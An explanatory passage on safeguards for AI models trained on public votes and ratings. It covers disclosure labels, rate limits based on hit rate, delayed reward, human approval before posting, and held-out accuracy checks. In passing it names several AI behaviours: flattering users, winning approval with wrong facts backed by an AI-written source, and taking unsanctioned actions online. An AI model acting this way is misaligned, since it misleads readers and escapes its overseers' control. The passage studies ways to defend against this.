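Disclosure is the easiest safeguard. X labels AI-written notes on the rating form, so raters know when an AI wrote the note they are judging. A label isn't consent, though, so a developer should also ask a forum's moderators to agree before a model posts there.

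Rate limits restrict how much damage a bad model can do. X sets each AI writer's daily limit according to its hit rate:

hit rate = (notes displayed − notes rated unhelpful) / all notes counted

A writer with 100 notes, of which 15 were displayed and 5 were found unhelpful, has a hit rate of 10% and may submit 50 notes a day. At 20%, the limit rises to 500. New writers must first pass a test that requires working links in at least 95% of their 50 latest notes. The test doesn't check whether the linked page supports the note, so a link to an AI-written page that gives 1912 would pass. The daily limit protects raters' time, but it gives more influence to the writers whose notes win the most approval.

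Delayed learning allows time for corrections. If an article gets 40 upvotes on the first day and a reader corrects it with a photograph of the plaque on the third, a model that trains every night will already have learned from the upvotes. A developer could wait two weeks before training on the votes and withhold the reward from any post with an unresolved factual objection. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI proposed a related remedy, giving heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help against flattery, which people may tire of, but it may not catch a wrong date, because readers who never discover the error can remain satisfied.

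The strictest safeguard is to have a person approve each post before the model publishes it. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that AI systems had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet, so the model also shouldn't have the technical means to post without that approval. Reviewers can stop dangerous or abusive posts, but the loop can then run only as fast as they work.

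A developer who trains on public reactions still needs people to check the accuracy of randomly chosen outputs, and should keep the results of those checks out of the reward. If votes rise while accuracy in the checks falls, the developer should stop training on the votes.
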